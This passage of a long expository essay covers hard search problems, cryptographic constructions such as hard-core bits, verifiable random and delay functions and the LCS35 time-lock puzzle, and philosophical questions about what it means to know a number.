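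Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do, and the hardness result casts some doubt on that practice. Daskalakis asked why we should expect players with limited computing power to reach an equilibrium that is infeasible to compute. The result is about the worst case, though, and existing methods do well on typical games.

Total search problems are probably not NP-complete. If one of them were, we could translate any formula into, say, a game, and use an equilibrium of the game to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Since every game has an equilibrium, even an unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate showing that it is unsatisfiable. Most researchers doubt that such certificates exist for all unsatisfiable formulas.

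### Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagons on a diamond-shaped board. Red tries to connect the top and bottom with an unbroken path, and Blue tries to connect the left and right. A full board always contains exactly one of these connections, so there are no draws. One of the players must therefore have a winning strategy, and in 1952 Nash observed that it is the first player.

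*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives the argument. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. Because the board looks the same from both sides, the first player could colour any hexagon, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as though they were the second player. The extra hexagon can only help, and if the strategy ever requires colouring it, the first player can colour any other free hexagon instead. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible.

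So we can predict which of two perfect players will win on a board of any size without examining any lines of play. But the argument does not produce a winning first move. Bodwin and Grossman studied a broader family of games in which the same argument guarantees a win for the first player. They proved that finding a winning first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. They started from partly filled Hex boards, for which deciding the winner was already known to be PSPACE-hard, and built each board into a larger game whose winning first moves reveal who would win on the original board. Finding a winning first move on an empty Hex board could still be easier.

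A winning first move also has no short certificate in general, because confirming that it wins may require a response to every possible reply by the opponent. These games therefore fall outside TFNP, even though a winning move always exists.

### Cutting many answers down to one

Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed that NP-complete problems are probably hard to solve even when they have only one solution. They found a fast random way to add conditions to a formula so that, with useful probability, exactly one of its solutions remains.

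Each condition requires the number of true variables in a random group to be odd or even. We toss a coin for each variable to decide whether it joins the group, and then toss another to choose odd or even. The three-variable formula used earlier to illustrate satisfiability has two solutions, one in which only $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and one in which only $x_2$ is true. If the group is a single variable or all three, one solution has an odd number of true variables in it and the other has an even number, so exactly one meets the condition. For the other four of the eight possible groups, the two solutions have the same parity, so both meet the condition or both fail it. One random condition therefore isolates a solution of this formula half the time.

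The general argument, for a formula with $n$ variables and $N$ solutions, has four steps.

1. Any given solution meets a random parity condition with probability 1/2. Two different solutions both meet it with probability 1/4, because whether one of them does is independent of whether the other does.
2. Choose $m$ so that $N$ lies between $2^m$ and $2^{m+1}$, and add $m + 2$ independent conditions. Each solution survives with probability $p = 1/2^{m+2}$, and each pair survives with probability $p^2$. The average number of survivors, $Np$, is between 1/4 and 1/2.
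3. A given solution is the only survivor with probability at least $p - Np^2$, since we subtract at most $p^2$ for each of the others. Two solutions cannot both be the only survivor, so we can add these probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{exactly one survives}] \ge Np(1 - Np) \ge \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

4. We don't know $N$, so we pick $m$ at random from $0, 1, \ldots, n-1$. The choice is right with probability at least $1/n$, which makes the overall chance of isolating one solution at least $1/(8n)$.

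With $2^{20}$ solutions, 21 conditions are enough, about one for each of the 20 bits needed to single out a solution. For a formula with 300 variables, each attempt has at least a 1 in 2,400 chance of success, and the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is less than 2%. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable, because the conditions can only remove solutions.

Suppose someone had a fast solver that worked only on formulas with exactly one solution. We could add random conditions to any formula, run the solver with a time limit, check its output against the original formula, and try again if it failed. This would give us a fast randomized method for every problem in NP. So a promise that there is only one solution doesn't make search easy in general, unless all of NP is easy for computers that can toss coins. Which solution survives the added conditions depends on the coin tosses, so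 repeated runs may return different solutions.

Removing the randomness from this proof would require an argument that fails for some oracles. Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow showed this in *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions* by constructing an oracle with which formulas that have at most one solution become easy while P and NP remain different.

Valiant and Vazirani also pointed out that cryptography depends on problems whose solutions are unique but hard to find. Their theorem supports the belief that such problems exist, but only in the sense that some inputs are hard, which is not enough for a secure code.

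## When one answer passes and still cannot be predicted

Cryptographers need problems that have a single solution and are hard on typical inputs, and many of their candidates involve the remainders of powers. For example, which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101? In symbols, we want an $x$ with

$$2^x \equiv 14 \pmod{101}.$$

When divided by 101, the powers $2^0, 2^1, 2^2, \ldots$ leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54, 7, 14 and so on. The remainders run through every number from 1 to 100 exactly once and start again at $2^{100}$. So 10 is the only exponent from 0 to 99 that leaves the remainder 14 and passes. We can check it by computing $2^{10} = 1{,}024 = 10 \times 101 + 14$.

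Mathematicians call $x$ the discrete logarithm of 14. With a 600-digit prime in place of 101 and a suitable base, the answer is still unique. Checking it takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, because repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find the answer on an ordinary computer, although Shor's quantum factoring method also works for discrete logarithms.

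### Easy and hard facts about the same exponent

Even without finding $x$, we can tell whether it is odd or even. The remainder of $2^{50}$ is 100, which is the same as $-1$ when counting in remainders of 101. Therefore

$$14^{50} \equiv (2^x)^{50} = (2^{50})^x \equiv (-1)^x \pmod{101}.$$

Finding the remainder of $14^{50}$ takes five squarings and two further multiplications. The remainder is 1, so $x$ is even. This test, Euler's criterion, takes about as much computation as a check and works for every odd prime.

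For 101, similar tests also reveal the rest of $x$. The remainder of $14^{25}$ shows that $x$ leaves 2 when divided by 4, and the remainder of $14^4$ shows, after at most 25 trials, that $x$ leaves 10 when divided by 25. Only 10 fits both. Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman found that this approach is fast whenever $p - 1$ has only small prime factors, as 100 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 does. Large primes $p$ with this property are rare, and cryptographers avoid them. If $p - 1$ is twice a large prime, the tests quickly reveal only whether $x$ is odd or even.

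Another yes-or-no question is whether $x$ lies in the lower half of its range, from 0 to 49. Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, proved that anyone who could answer such questions could find the whole exponent. Their procedure finds the binary digits of $x$ from right to left. Euler's criterion gives the last digit. If it is 1, we divide by 2 to make the exponent even. Then we take a square root, which halves the exponent, so the next digit becomes the last.

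Every square has two square roots, but only one has the exponent we want. The roots of 14 are 32 and 69, since $32^2$ and $69^2$ both leave a remainder of 14. We want 32, which is $2^5$, rather than 69, which is $2^{55}$. A fast method finds both roots, but choosing between them requires knowing which exponent is in the lower half.

| Number | Exponent | Digit | After removing the digit | Square roots | Root with exponent in the lower half |
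|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | even | 0 | 14 | 32, 69 | 32 |
| 32 | odd | 1 | 16 | 4, 97 | 4 |
| 4 | even | 0 | 4 | 2, 99 | 2 |
| 2 | odd | 1 | 1 | stop | |

The digits read from the bottom up are 1010, which is how 10 is written in binary. A prime with 2,048 binary digits would need about 2,048 answers of this kind.

A guesser that is right only 51% of the time would also be enough. We can disguise a question about discrete logarithms each time we ask it, so repeating it helps even against a predictor that always makes the same mistakes, which was not true for satisfiability. Multiplying a number by $2^{2r}$ for a random $r$ adds $2r$ to its exponent and gives a random number of the same type. We can then turn a guess about the new number's roots into a guess about the original number's roots. Each new $r$ gives an independent guess, and the majority of 40,000 guesses is wrong only about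 three times in 100,000.

The translation fails if adding $2r$ makes the exponent wrap around from the end of its range to the beginning. To make this rare, Blum and Micali divide the range into many short stretches, guess which one contains $x$, and shift that stretch to the start. If the guess is wrong, the resulting exponent fails the check $2^x \equiv y$, and they try the next stretch. The procedure takes polynomial time as long as the guesser's advantage over a coin toss is not vanishingly small.

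If finding discrete logarithms is infeasible for a suitable large prime, no feasible method can guess which half of its range $x$ lies in noticeably better than a coin toss. The check determines both that half and the last digit of $x$, but only the last digit is easy to predict.

### One-way permutations and hard-core bits

The function that takes $x$ to the remainder of $2^x$ is a candidate for a one-way permutation. A permutation $f$ rearranges a set, so every element $y$ is $f(x)$ for exactly one $x$. It is one-way if a polynomial-time procedure can compute it, but every polynomial-time procedure for recovering a random $x$ from $f(x)$ succeeds with only negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed $c$, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ as the input length $n$ grows. Anyone can check a proposed $x$ by computing $f(x)$ and comparing it with $y$.

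A hard-core bit of $f$ is a yes-or-no fact about $x$ that is easy to compute from $x$ but infeasible to guess from $f(x)$ with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. For example, if $f$ is modular exponentiation, the function that the discrete logarithm inverts, then whether $x$ lies in the upper half of the range of exponents is a hard-core bit, provided $f$ is one-way.

A function can be hard to invert even if a particular digit of its input $x$ is easy to guess. Given a one-way permutation, we can build a new one that copies the first digit of its input to the output and applies the old permutation to the rest. The new permutation is still hard to invert, even though its output reveals the first digit. A similar construction can reveal any other digit, or the parity of all the digits.

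Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way around this in 1989, by choosing the fact at random. Take a random group of the digits of $x$, publish the group, and ask whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. (Valiant and Vazirani used the same kind of random parity to isolate one solution of a formula.) If $x$ is 1010 and the group consists of the first two digits, the group contains a single 1, so the answer is odd. Writing the group as a string $r$ with a 1 for each chosen position, the answer is

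$$x \cdot r = x_1 r_1 + x_2 r_2 + \cdots + x_n r_n \pmod 2.$$

The Goldreich–Levin theorem, as Trevisan (2002), in *Notes for Lecture 14*, states it for one-way permutations, is that this parity is always a hard-core bit. In the notation of *Lecture 5*, from an MIT cryptography course, every feasible guesser $A$ has a negligible function $\mu$ for which

$$\Pr_{x,r}\big[A(f(x), r) = x \cdot r\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu(n).$$

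The proof turns a guesser that beats this bound into a method for inverting $f$. *Lecture 4* (Srinivasan and Shah, 2023) develops the proof in stages, starting with the case of a perfect guesser.

1. If the guesser is always right, we ask about groups that contain a single digit. Each answer is one digit of $x$, so $n$ questions are enough.
2. If the guesser is right somewhat more than 3/4 of the time, it may still be wrong about every single-digit group. So to find the first digit, we pick a random group and ask about it twice, once with the first digit in the group and once without. The two true answers differ exactly when the digit is 1. Each question is about a random group, so each guess is wrong less than 1/4 of the time, and both are right more than half the time. Repeating this with new groups and taking the majority gives the digit.
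3. If the guesser is right only 55% of the time, two guesses in a row are too unreliable, because the chance of at least one error can reach 90%. We can avoid one of them by choosing a few random groups and simply assuming answers for them. Combining these groups in every possible way gives many more groups, whose answers follow from the assumed ones. For each of the new groups, we only need the guesser for the version with the digit switched in or out.

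For an $x$ with 300 digits, 16 starting groups are enough. They combine into 65,535 groups, and there are 65,536 ways to assume the starting groups' answers. The right one leads to all 300 digits of $x$ at least half the time. We don't know which one is right, so we work out a candidate for $x$ from each and compute $f$ of the candidates until one gives $y$. The guesser answers about 20 million questions, far fewer than $2^{300}$.

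A guesser's success rate is an average over all $x$, so the guesser may do well on some inputs and badly on others. A guesser that is right 55% of the time overall must be right at least 52.5% of the time on at least 5% of the inputs. Inverting $f$ on a fixed share of those inputs is enough to contradict the assumption that $f$ is one-way.

The last step of the proof needs the verifier to pick out the right candidate. So the same quick check that leaves $x$ unpredictable would also let someone who could predict one parity slightly better than chance find the whole answer.

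### Unpredictable with zero entropy

Claude Shannon's entropy, the measure used for problems with many answers, depends only on the probabilities of the possible answers given what someone knows. Given $y$, only one exponent passes, so it has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, which leaves $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of uncertainty about $x$. Entropy does not take into account how long it would take to find that exponent.

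Blum and Micali illustrate the difference with a bet on a coin already spinning in the air. A player with a pocket calculator still wins only half the time, because the coin lands before the player can calculate anything useful. A player with a powerful computer and a camera that measures the coin's speed might win 51% of the time. As in Goldreich's account of coin tosses, randomness depends on the predictor's computing power.

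Their generator of unpredictable bits uses the same idea. It starts from a secret number, the seed, and repeatedly replaces the current number $x$ with the remainder when $2^x$ is divided by a fixed number. If the divisor is 101 and the seed is 10, this gives 10, 14, 22, 77, 61. The generator records a 1 for each number that is at most 50 and a 0 for each larger one, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and then outputs these bits in reverse order.

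The reversal matters because in the forward direction, someone who knew one number could compute the next. In reverse, someone who has seen the bits for 61, 77 and 22 must predict the bit for 14. This is the hard-core bit, and even if they knew the number 22 itself, they would still have to determine which half contains the exponent that produces 22.

A seed of 2,048 bits can produce a million output bits this way, for a suitable prime. Since the seed determines the output, the output has at most 2,048 bits of entropy. Andrew Yao proved that if no feasible method can predict each next bit from the earlier ones, then no feasible statistical test can tell the output from coin tosses. So if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, no one with limited computing power can distinguish the output from a million random bits.

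It would not be enough for this if only the whole number were hard to predict. Blum and Micali point to an earlier generator by Adi Shamir, whose numbers are as hard to predict as the RSA system is to break, but could still have a special form that makes many of their individual digits easy to guess.

### Verifiable random functions

Suppose a lottery operator draws a winning number each week using a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret seed and the week number into a random-looking value. Players could not predict the value, but they could not check it, so the operator could announce a different one undetected. Publishing the seed would let everyone check past draws, but also compute all future ones.

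Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999), in *Verifiable Random Functions*, showed how to have both properties. The owner of the function publishes a public key and keeps a secret key. From the secret key and an input, the owner computes a value and a proof, and anyone can check the proof with the public key. The definition has three main requirements:

- The verifier accepts the proof of the correct value.
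- For each input, at most one value has a proof that the verifier will accept, except with tiny probability. This must hold for every public key, including one that a dishonest owner has designed to cheat.
- A feasible adversary may ask for the values and proofs at any inputs it likes. It then chooses a new input and receives either the true value or a random string. It must be unable to tell which, except with a negligible advantage over guessing.

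Ordinary digital signatures don't meet these requirements, although outsiders cannot forge them and anyone can check them. Many signature schemes accept several signatures for one message, so a lottery operator could generate a few and announce the most convenient one. A fixed rule for choosing the signature wouldn't help if the verifier couldn't confirm that the signer had followed it.

The construction in the paper starts from the RSA system. The public key contains a number $m$, the product of two secret primes, and a random number $s$. Each input $i$ has its own prime exponent $e_i$, larger than $m$, and its value is the number $v$ for which

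$$v^{e_i} \equiv s \pmod m.$$

Suppose $m = 33$ and $s = 5$, and the exponents for the first two inputs are 37 and 43. The values are 26 and 14, and anyone can check that $26^{37}$ and $14^{43}$ both leave remainder 5 when divided by 33. The owner, who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$, can compute 26 as the remainder when $5^{13}$ is divided by 33. The exponent 13 works because $37 \times 13 = 481$ is one more than a multiple of $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. Someone who doesn't know the factors of a large $m$ has no known way to find the right exponent, and seeing the value for one input does not help with the next.

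These values are unpredictable, but they might still look different from random strings. Micali and colleagues therefore output the parity of a random group of the digits of $v$, as in the Goldreich–Levin theorem. The group must go into the public key so that others can check the parity, but Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had shown that fixing a public group in advance can fail for functions of this kind. The construction avoids this problem by allowing only very short inputs at first, then uses a tree of such functions to handle inputs of any length. It is secure if inverting RSA with large prime exponents is infeasible.

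The owner of a verifiable random function can predict all of its values. A lottery operator who used one to draw numbers could not change next week's number but could compute it in advance and buy a ticket for it.

### A puzzle that was meant to take 35 years

Requiring a long computation that extra computers cannot shorten can keep an answer from everyone for a while, including the person who runs the lottery. In a talk about such computations, Ronald Rivest illustrated why extra computers don't help by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

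Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in April 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes the design, which he had developed with Shamir and David Wagner. He published a number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and a number of steps $t$. Solvers had to start from 2 and square $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time, to find the remainder of $2^{2^t}$. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the work does not divide up among many machines.

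The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut. For example, squaring 3 five times and keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time gives 9, 4, 16, 25 and 9, so $3^{32}$ leaves a remainder of 9. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every 30 steps, so they can replace the exponent 32 with 2 and get $3^2 = 9$ directly. For a large $n$, nobody knows how to use this shortcut without the factors.

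The LCS35 puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings and came with a time capsule that was to stay closed for 35 years unless someone solved the puzzle first. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it on 15 April 2019, after three and a half years of computing. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), this was 15 years earlier than MIT's scientists had expected. Fabrot used one processor core, according to Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, and beat a second team, led by the technology executive Simon Peffers, by a few days.

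Fabrot's computer averaged about 700,000 squarings per second. He found no way around the squarings, as the design intended. The 35-year estimate was wrong because it also depended on how fast computers would be able to do each squaring, which the mathematics does not determine. Rivest issued a new puzzle in 2019, intended to last at least another 15 years.

### Delays that anyone can check

LCS35 would not work as a lottery, because its maker could know the answer in advance. Checking the answer also requires either the secret factors or a repeat of the whole computation. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defined a function without these drawbacks. Computing it must take a set number of steps in sequence, even with many processors. Anyone must be able to check the result very quickly, and finding a second result that passes for the same input must be infeasible.

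One example is a lottery that draws its numbers from closing stock prices, using one bit for each stock according to whether it rose or fell. A trader who can nudge 10 stocks up or down just before the market closes can compute all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible draws and pick the best one. If the draw also requires an hour of computation on the closing prices, the market will have closed before the trader finds out which outcome is best.

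Repeating a scrambling function many times over would create the delay, but each player who wanted to check the draw would have to spend the hour too. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a quick check for repeated squaring. The claim to check is that

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N,$$

where $g$ comes from the input, $T$ is the number of squarings, and nobody knows the factors of $N$. The check, as Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, present it, goes as follows. The numbers in brackets continue the example with $N = 77$, $g = 3$, $T = 5$ and $y = 9$.

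1. The person who did the squarings, the prover, announces $y$. The verifier then picks a random prime $\ell$ from a very large set ($\ell = 7$).
2. The prover divides $2^T$ by $\ell$, getting a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ ($32 = 4 \times 7 + 4$, so $q = 4$ and $r = 4$), and sends $\pi = g^q \bmod N$ ($3^4 = 81$, which leaves 4).
3. The verifier works out $r$ independently and accepts if $\pi^\ell g^r$ leaves the remainder $y$ ($4^7$ leaves 60, $3^4$ leaves 4, and $60 \times 4 = 240$ leaves 9).

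An honest prover always passes, because $\pi^\ell g^r = g^{q\ell + r} = g^{2^T}$. The verifier needs only $r$, the remainder of $2^T$ after division by $\ell$, and not $2^T$ itself, which would have a billion binary digits for a realistic $T$. Repeated squaring finds $r$ in about $\log_2 T$ steps. With $T = 2^{30}$, the prover does about a billion squarings and perhaps 1% extra work for the proof. The verifier does about 30 multiplications to find $r$ and then computes two fairly small powers.

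Suppose the prover announces $y$ multiplied by another number $w$. To pass, the prover must multiply $\pi$ by a number whose $\ell$th power is $w$. But the prover has to commit to $w$ before learning $\ell$, and taking $\ell$th roots seems infeasible without the factors of $N$. The prover could guess $\ell$ in advance and choose $w$ to match, but this has almost no chance of working if the verifier chooses among $2^{128}$ primes.

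One exception is easy to find. For odd $\ell$, the number $-1$ is its own $\ell$th root, so the check in the example would also accept 68, which is $-9$, if 4 were replaced by 73, which is $-4$. Practical versions that work with remainders treat $y$ and $N - y$ as the same answer.

The prover can derive $\ell$ from the claim with a public scrambling function, so the verifier doesn't have to be present to choose the prime and anyone can check the proof later. But a cheating prover can then try many false claims in private until one produces a prime that lets it pass. The survey describes such an attack and recommends using a set of $2^{256}$ primes instead of $2^{128}$ to prevent it.

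### If the assumptions are wrong

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, that discrete logarithms are hard to find, or that repeated squaring cannot be done much faster in parallel. In a partial result, Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved that any method that speeds up repeated squaring using only general arithmetic operations would yield a way to factor $N$. Their proof doesn't rule out faster methods that use the numbers' digits directly.

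Such assumptions sometimes fail. MinRoot, a proposed delay function, repeatedly computes powers modulo a known 256-bit prime. Boneh and colleagues report that other researchers later found a way to speed up this computation with enough processors.

If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist, because a fast method could find $x$ one digit at a time, just as it could find the values of a formula's variables. Hard-core bits would not exist either, since they can exist only for one-way functions (Srinivasan and Nekriach, 2023, *Lecture 3*). A fast search could also find a seed of Blum and Micali's generator that fits the bits seen so far. Once those bits ruled out nearly all the wrong seeds, the search could usually predict the next bit.

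The verifiable random function of Micali and colleagues would become predictable, but its check would remain reliable. For any input, a fast search could find a value and a proof that the verifier accepts, and the value would be right because only one value has such a proof. Wesolowski's delay function would lose both properties. Anyone could factor $N$ and use the shortcut to skip the squarings, and could also compute the roots needed to prove a false result.

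A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any of these constructions is safe, because it would not rule out Impagliazzo's Pessiland, a hypothetical world with many hard problems but no one-way functions.

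## Having a description of an answer and knowing the answer

The phrase "the exponent from 0 to 99 for which $2^x$ leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101" describes only the number 10. If we replace 101 with a suitable 600-digit prime, a phrase of the same kind still describes exactly one number, but nobody may be able to find it. Someone who has the phrase can work out whether the number is odd or even, and can check whether any given number is the right one. Do they know which number it is?

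### Meno's paradox

An ancient version of this problem appears in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Meno has failed to define virtue, and Socrates suggests that they look for the definition together. Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he came across it. Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma. People cannot search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for (translation given by Haslanger in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*).

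*Meno's Paradox*, a set of notes hosted by Fordham University, illustrates the second half of the dilemma with the word "chiliagon". Someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether the right definition is a polygon with 1,000 angles or one with 1,001.

The dilemma leaves out people who can test for an answer they don't yet have. Before 2020, anyone looking for a divisor of the 250-digit number RSA-250 knew exactly what to look for and could have recognised it with one division. A verifier therefore resolves Meno's question about recognition, but it helps much less with his question about how to search.

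Socrates replies to Meno by drawing a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet. He asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of 16, and then three feet, which gives nine. He can reject both answers by counting, but he cannot find the right one until Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul had the knowledge before birth and is recollecting it. But counting is enough to explain how the boy recognises his mistakes. Neither Socrates nor Meno has a comparable test for virtue.

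### Known integers

Mathematicians often speak of "known" primes, and Aaronson asks what they mean. When he wrote in 2011, the largest known prime was

$$p = 2^{43112609} - 1,$$

which has 12,978,189 digits. Knowing a prime can't require writing out its digits. If someone proved that $2^k - 1$ was prime for a $k$ so large that the digits would not fit on Earth, most mathematicians would still call it a known prime. Nor does anyone think of $2^{2^{1000}}$ as an unknown power of 2.

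Perhaps, then, a known prime only needs an expression that picks out exactly one number and a proof that the number is prime. But in that case anyone can break the record immediately with

$$p' = \text{the first prime larger than } 2^{43112609} - 1.$$

There is always a prime between $N$ and $2N$, so $p'$ exists. A program that tests the numbers after $p$ in order will find it, and we can calculate a limit on how many steps it needs. Still, hardly anyone would call $p'$ a known prime.

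Aaronson suggests that the difference is how quickly we can get from the expression to the digits. An algorithm can take any $k$ and output the digits of $2^k - 1$ in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. This is especially easy in binary, where $2^k - 1$ is a row of $k$ ones. Nobody has a similarly efficient algorithm that provably outputs the first prime larger than $2^k - 1$. For $k = 7$, we start from 127, reject 129 because it is $3 \times 43$, and find 131. For $k = 43{,}112{,}609$, primes near $2^k - 1$ are about 30 million apart on average, and the next one could be much further away.

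Even testing one candidate for $p'$ would be harder than testing $p$. Proofs that very large numbers $N$ are prime usually rely on the factors of $N - 1$ or $N + 1$, according to PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes* (1994, still updated). For $N = 2^k - 1$, $N + 1$ is a power of 2, which allows a simple test. We start with 4, then repeatedly square, subtract 2 and keep the remainder after division by $N$. If $k$ is an odd prime, $N$ is prime exactly when the remainder after $k - 2$ rounds is 0. For $N = 31$ and $k = 5$, the three remainders are 14, 8 and 0. A typical number near $p$ has no neighbour that is so easy to factor, and the general tests run in polynomial time but are far too slow in practice for numbers of this size.

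The record has changed since 2011. Luke Durant found on 12 October 2024 that $2^{136279841} - 1$ is prime, according to GIMPS (2024), a volunteer project that searches for primes of this form. This prime has 41,024,320 digits and was still the largest known in July 2026, when $p$ ranked seventh on the PrimePages list. None of the six larger primes on the list is $p'$, because $p'$ is less than $2p$ and so has as many digits as $p$, while the smallest of the six has about 448,000 more.

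### How a theorem could make a number known

Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between two consecutive $n$-digit primes is never more than about $n^2$. If he was right, a program looking for the next prime never needs more than about $n^2$ tests, each of which takes polynomial time. Aaronson accepts in a footnote that $p'$ would count as a known prime if someone proved the conjecture.

This seems odd, because the proof would not give anyone the digits of $p'$ or change the program for finding them. If the conjecture is true, the program already runs in polynomial time, and a proof would only assure us of that. The assurance might not be of much practical use, since $n^2$ is about 170 trillion for a number as long as $p$. But the criterion was never meant to require having the digits, or even being able to store them. It counts $2^{2^{1000}}$ as known because we have a method that we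 can prove is efficient, and a proof of Cramér's conjecture would give us such a method for $p'$.

A proof would also provide the fast way of finding primes without randomness that Terence Tao asked for. Testing whether a number is prime needs no random choices, so one method is to start at the smallest number of the required length and test each number in turn. This works well in practice. For 1,000 digits, the fourth odd number it tests is the prime $10^{999} + 7$. But to prove that it is always fast, we would have to rule out very long gaps between primes.

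Even the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how primes are distributed, is not enough. For primes with $n$ binary digits, it only limits the gap to about $n \cdot 2^{n/2}$, which is more than $10^{500}$ for primes with 1,000 decimal digits. According to Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that several teams of mathematicians have since checked it. Even with the proof, $p'$ would remain unknown by Aaronson's criterion, because the number of tests could still be exponential.

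A gap within this limit can change only about the last half of the digits of $p$, apart from a possible carry. So if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, we can predict roughly the first 6.5 million digits of $p'$ by copying them from $p$. But we know only that the last digit of $p'$ is 1, 3, 7 or 9, even though we can work out the last digit of $p$ in our heads. Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, and 43,112,609 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so $2^{43112609}$ ends in 2 and $p$ ends in 1.

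The criterion also needs care when applied to a single number. Some short program prints the digits of RSA-250's smaller factor very quickly because it contains them. Such a program existed before 2020, but nobody could have picked it out. That is why Aaronson asks for an algorithm that works for every $k$. But we know the smaller factor of RSA-250, because someone found and published it, even though there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smaller factor of an arbitrary number. The phrase "the smaller factor of RSA-250" was never enough to know the number. We know a number if we have at least one description of it, such as a decimal numeral, that leads quickly to its digits.

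### Which number is that?

In *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers*, published posthumously in 2023, the philosopher Saul Kripke asked which ways of writing a number are "buck-stoppers", terms that leave no room for the further question "but which number is that?" If someone mentions the greatest common divisor of 12 and 64, it makes sense to ask which number that is, but not to ask again once they reply "four".

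Kripke thought the buck-stoppers for us are decimal numerals and the corresponding number words, because a proper notation should reveal the structure of what it stands for. The numeral 24 shows that the number is two tens and four ones, while "the number of hours in a day" names the same number without showing this. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Dongwoo Kim argued in 2021 that Kripke's explanation has counterintuitive consequences, but he agreed that decimal numerals are special and proposed a different reason why.

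What counts as a buck-stopper depends on the person. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, describe a phone call in which someone in Paris says that people must stay two metres apart. A friend in Kansas may reasonably ask how far that is, and "a little over six and a half feet" answers the question. A row of 24 strokes also identifies a number, but most people would have to count the strokes to say which number it is.

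Long numerals challenge the idea that having a number's digits is always enough to know which number it is. Tyler Burge pointed out that we need to group or simplify the digits of a 37-digit numeral before we can grasp which number it names. Shapiro and colleagues think that no notation would let us grasp the product of two 60-digit primes in this way. Even with every digit on the page, it still seems sensible to ask which number this is. A computer setting up a secure connection, however, needs only the digits.

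Philosophers have noticed the same thing about knowing who someone is. W. V. O. Quine argued that it depends on the context and on our interests. We may know someone's name and want to know their face, or the reverse. Steven Boër and William Lycan developed this idea in *Knowing Who* (1986), where they argued that knowing who someone is always means knowing it for some purpose. Their account also applies to numbers. The description "the first prime larger than $p$" is enough to settle an argument about whether there is a largest prime, but "the smaller factor of this public key" doesn't help anyone read encrypted messages.

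Shapiro and colleagues nevertheless defend a notion of knowing which number that does not vary in this way. Computability theory, the study of what can be computed at all, idealises people as having unlimited time, memory and attention. For them, a row of strokes of any length would be a buck-stopper because it directly shows how many things there are, and the efficiency of the notation would not matter. But such a person could also calculate $p'$, so this idealisation removes the difference that Aaronson was trying to explain. It is more useful for studying what is computable in principle than what anyone actually knows.

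Some notations would also make hard problems look easy. If we wrote every number as a product of primes, factoring would take no work. Shapiro and colleagues accept a notation only if some algorithm can get from each numeral to the next, as we do when we count. Prime factorisations pass this test because the algorithm can be slow, but they would probably fail if it had to be fast. For example, to count on from $2^5$, we would have to write 33 as $3 \times 11$. A fast way to count in this notation would therefore give us a fast way to factor every number of the form $2^k + 1$, and none is known.

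### Knowing every consequence

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the logician Jaakko Hintikka gave an influential formal account of knowledge based on possible situations, or "possible worlds". You know a fact if it holds in every situation consistent with your information. You know who stole the money if the thief is the same person in all of those situations, but not if the thief is Smith in some and Jones in others.

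This account works badly for mathematics. Arithmetic is the same in every possible situation, so "the first prime larger than $p$" refers to the same number in all of them, and the account implies that everyone knows which number $p'$ is.

If knowing a fact means that it holds in every situation your information leaves open, then you know every logical consequence of what you know, because those consequences hold in the same situations. You would therefore know all the theorems that follow from the rules of arithmetic. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. But people can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. As Aaronson notes, Robert Stalnaker pointed out that philosophers mostly think about facts they already have, which a logically omniscient person would have no reason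 to do.

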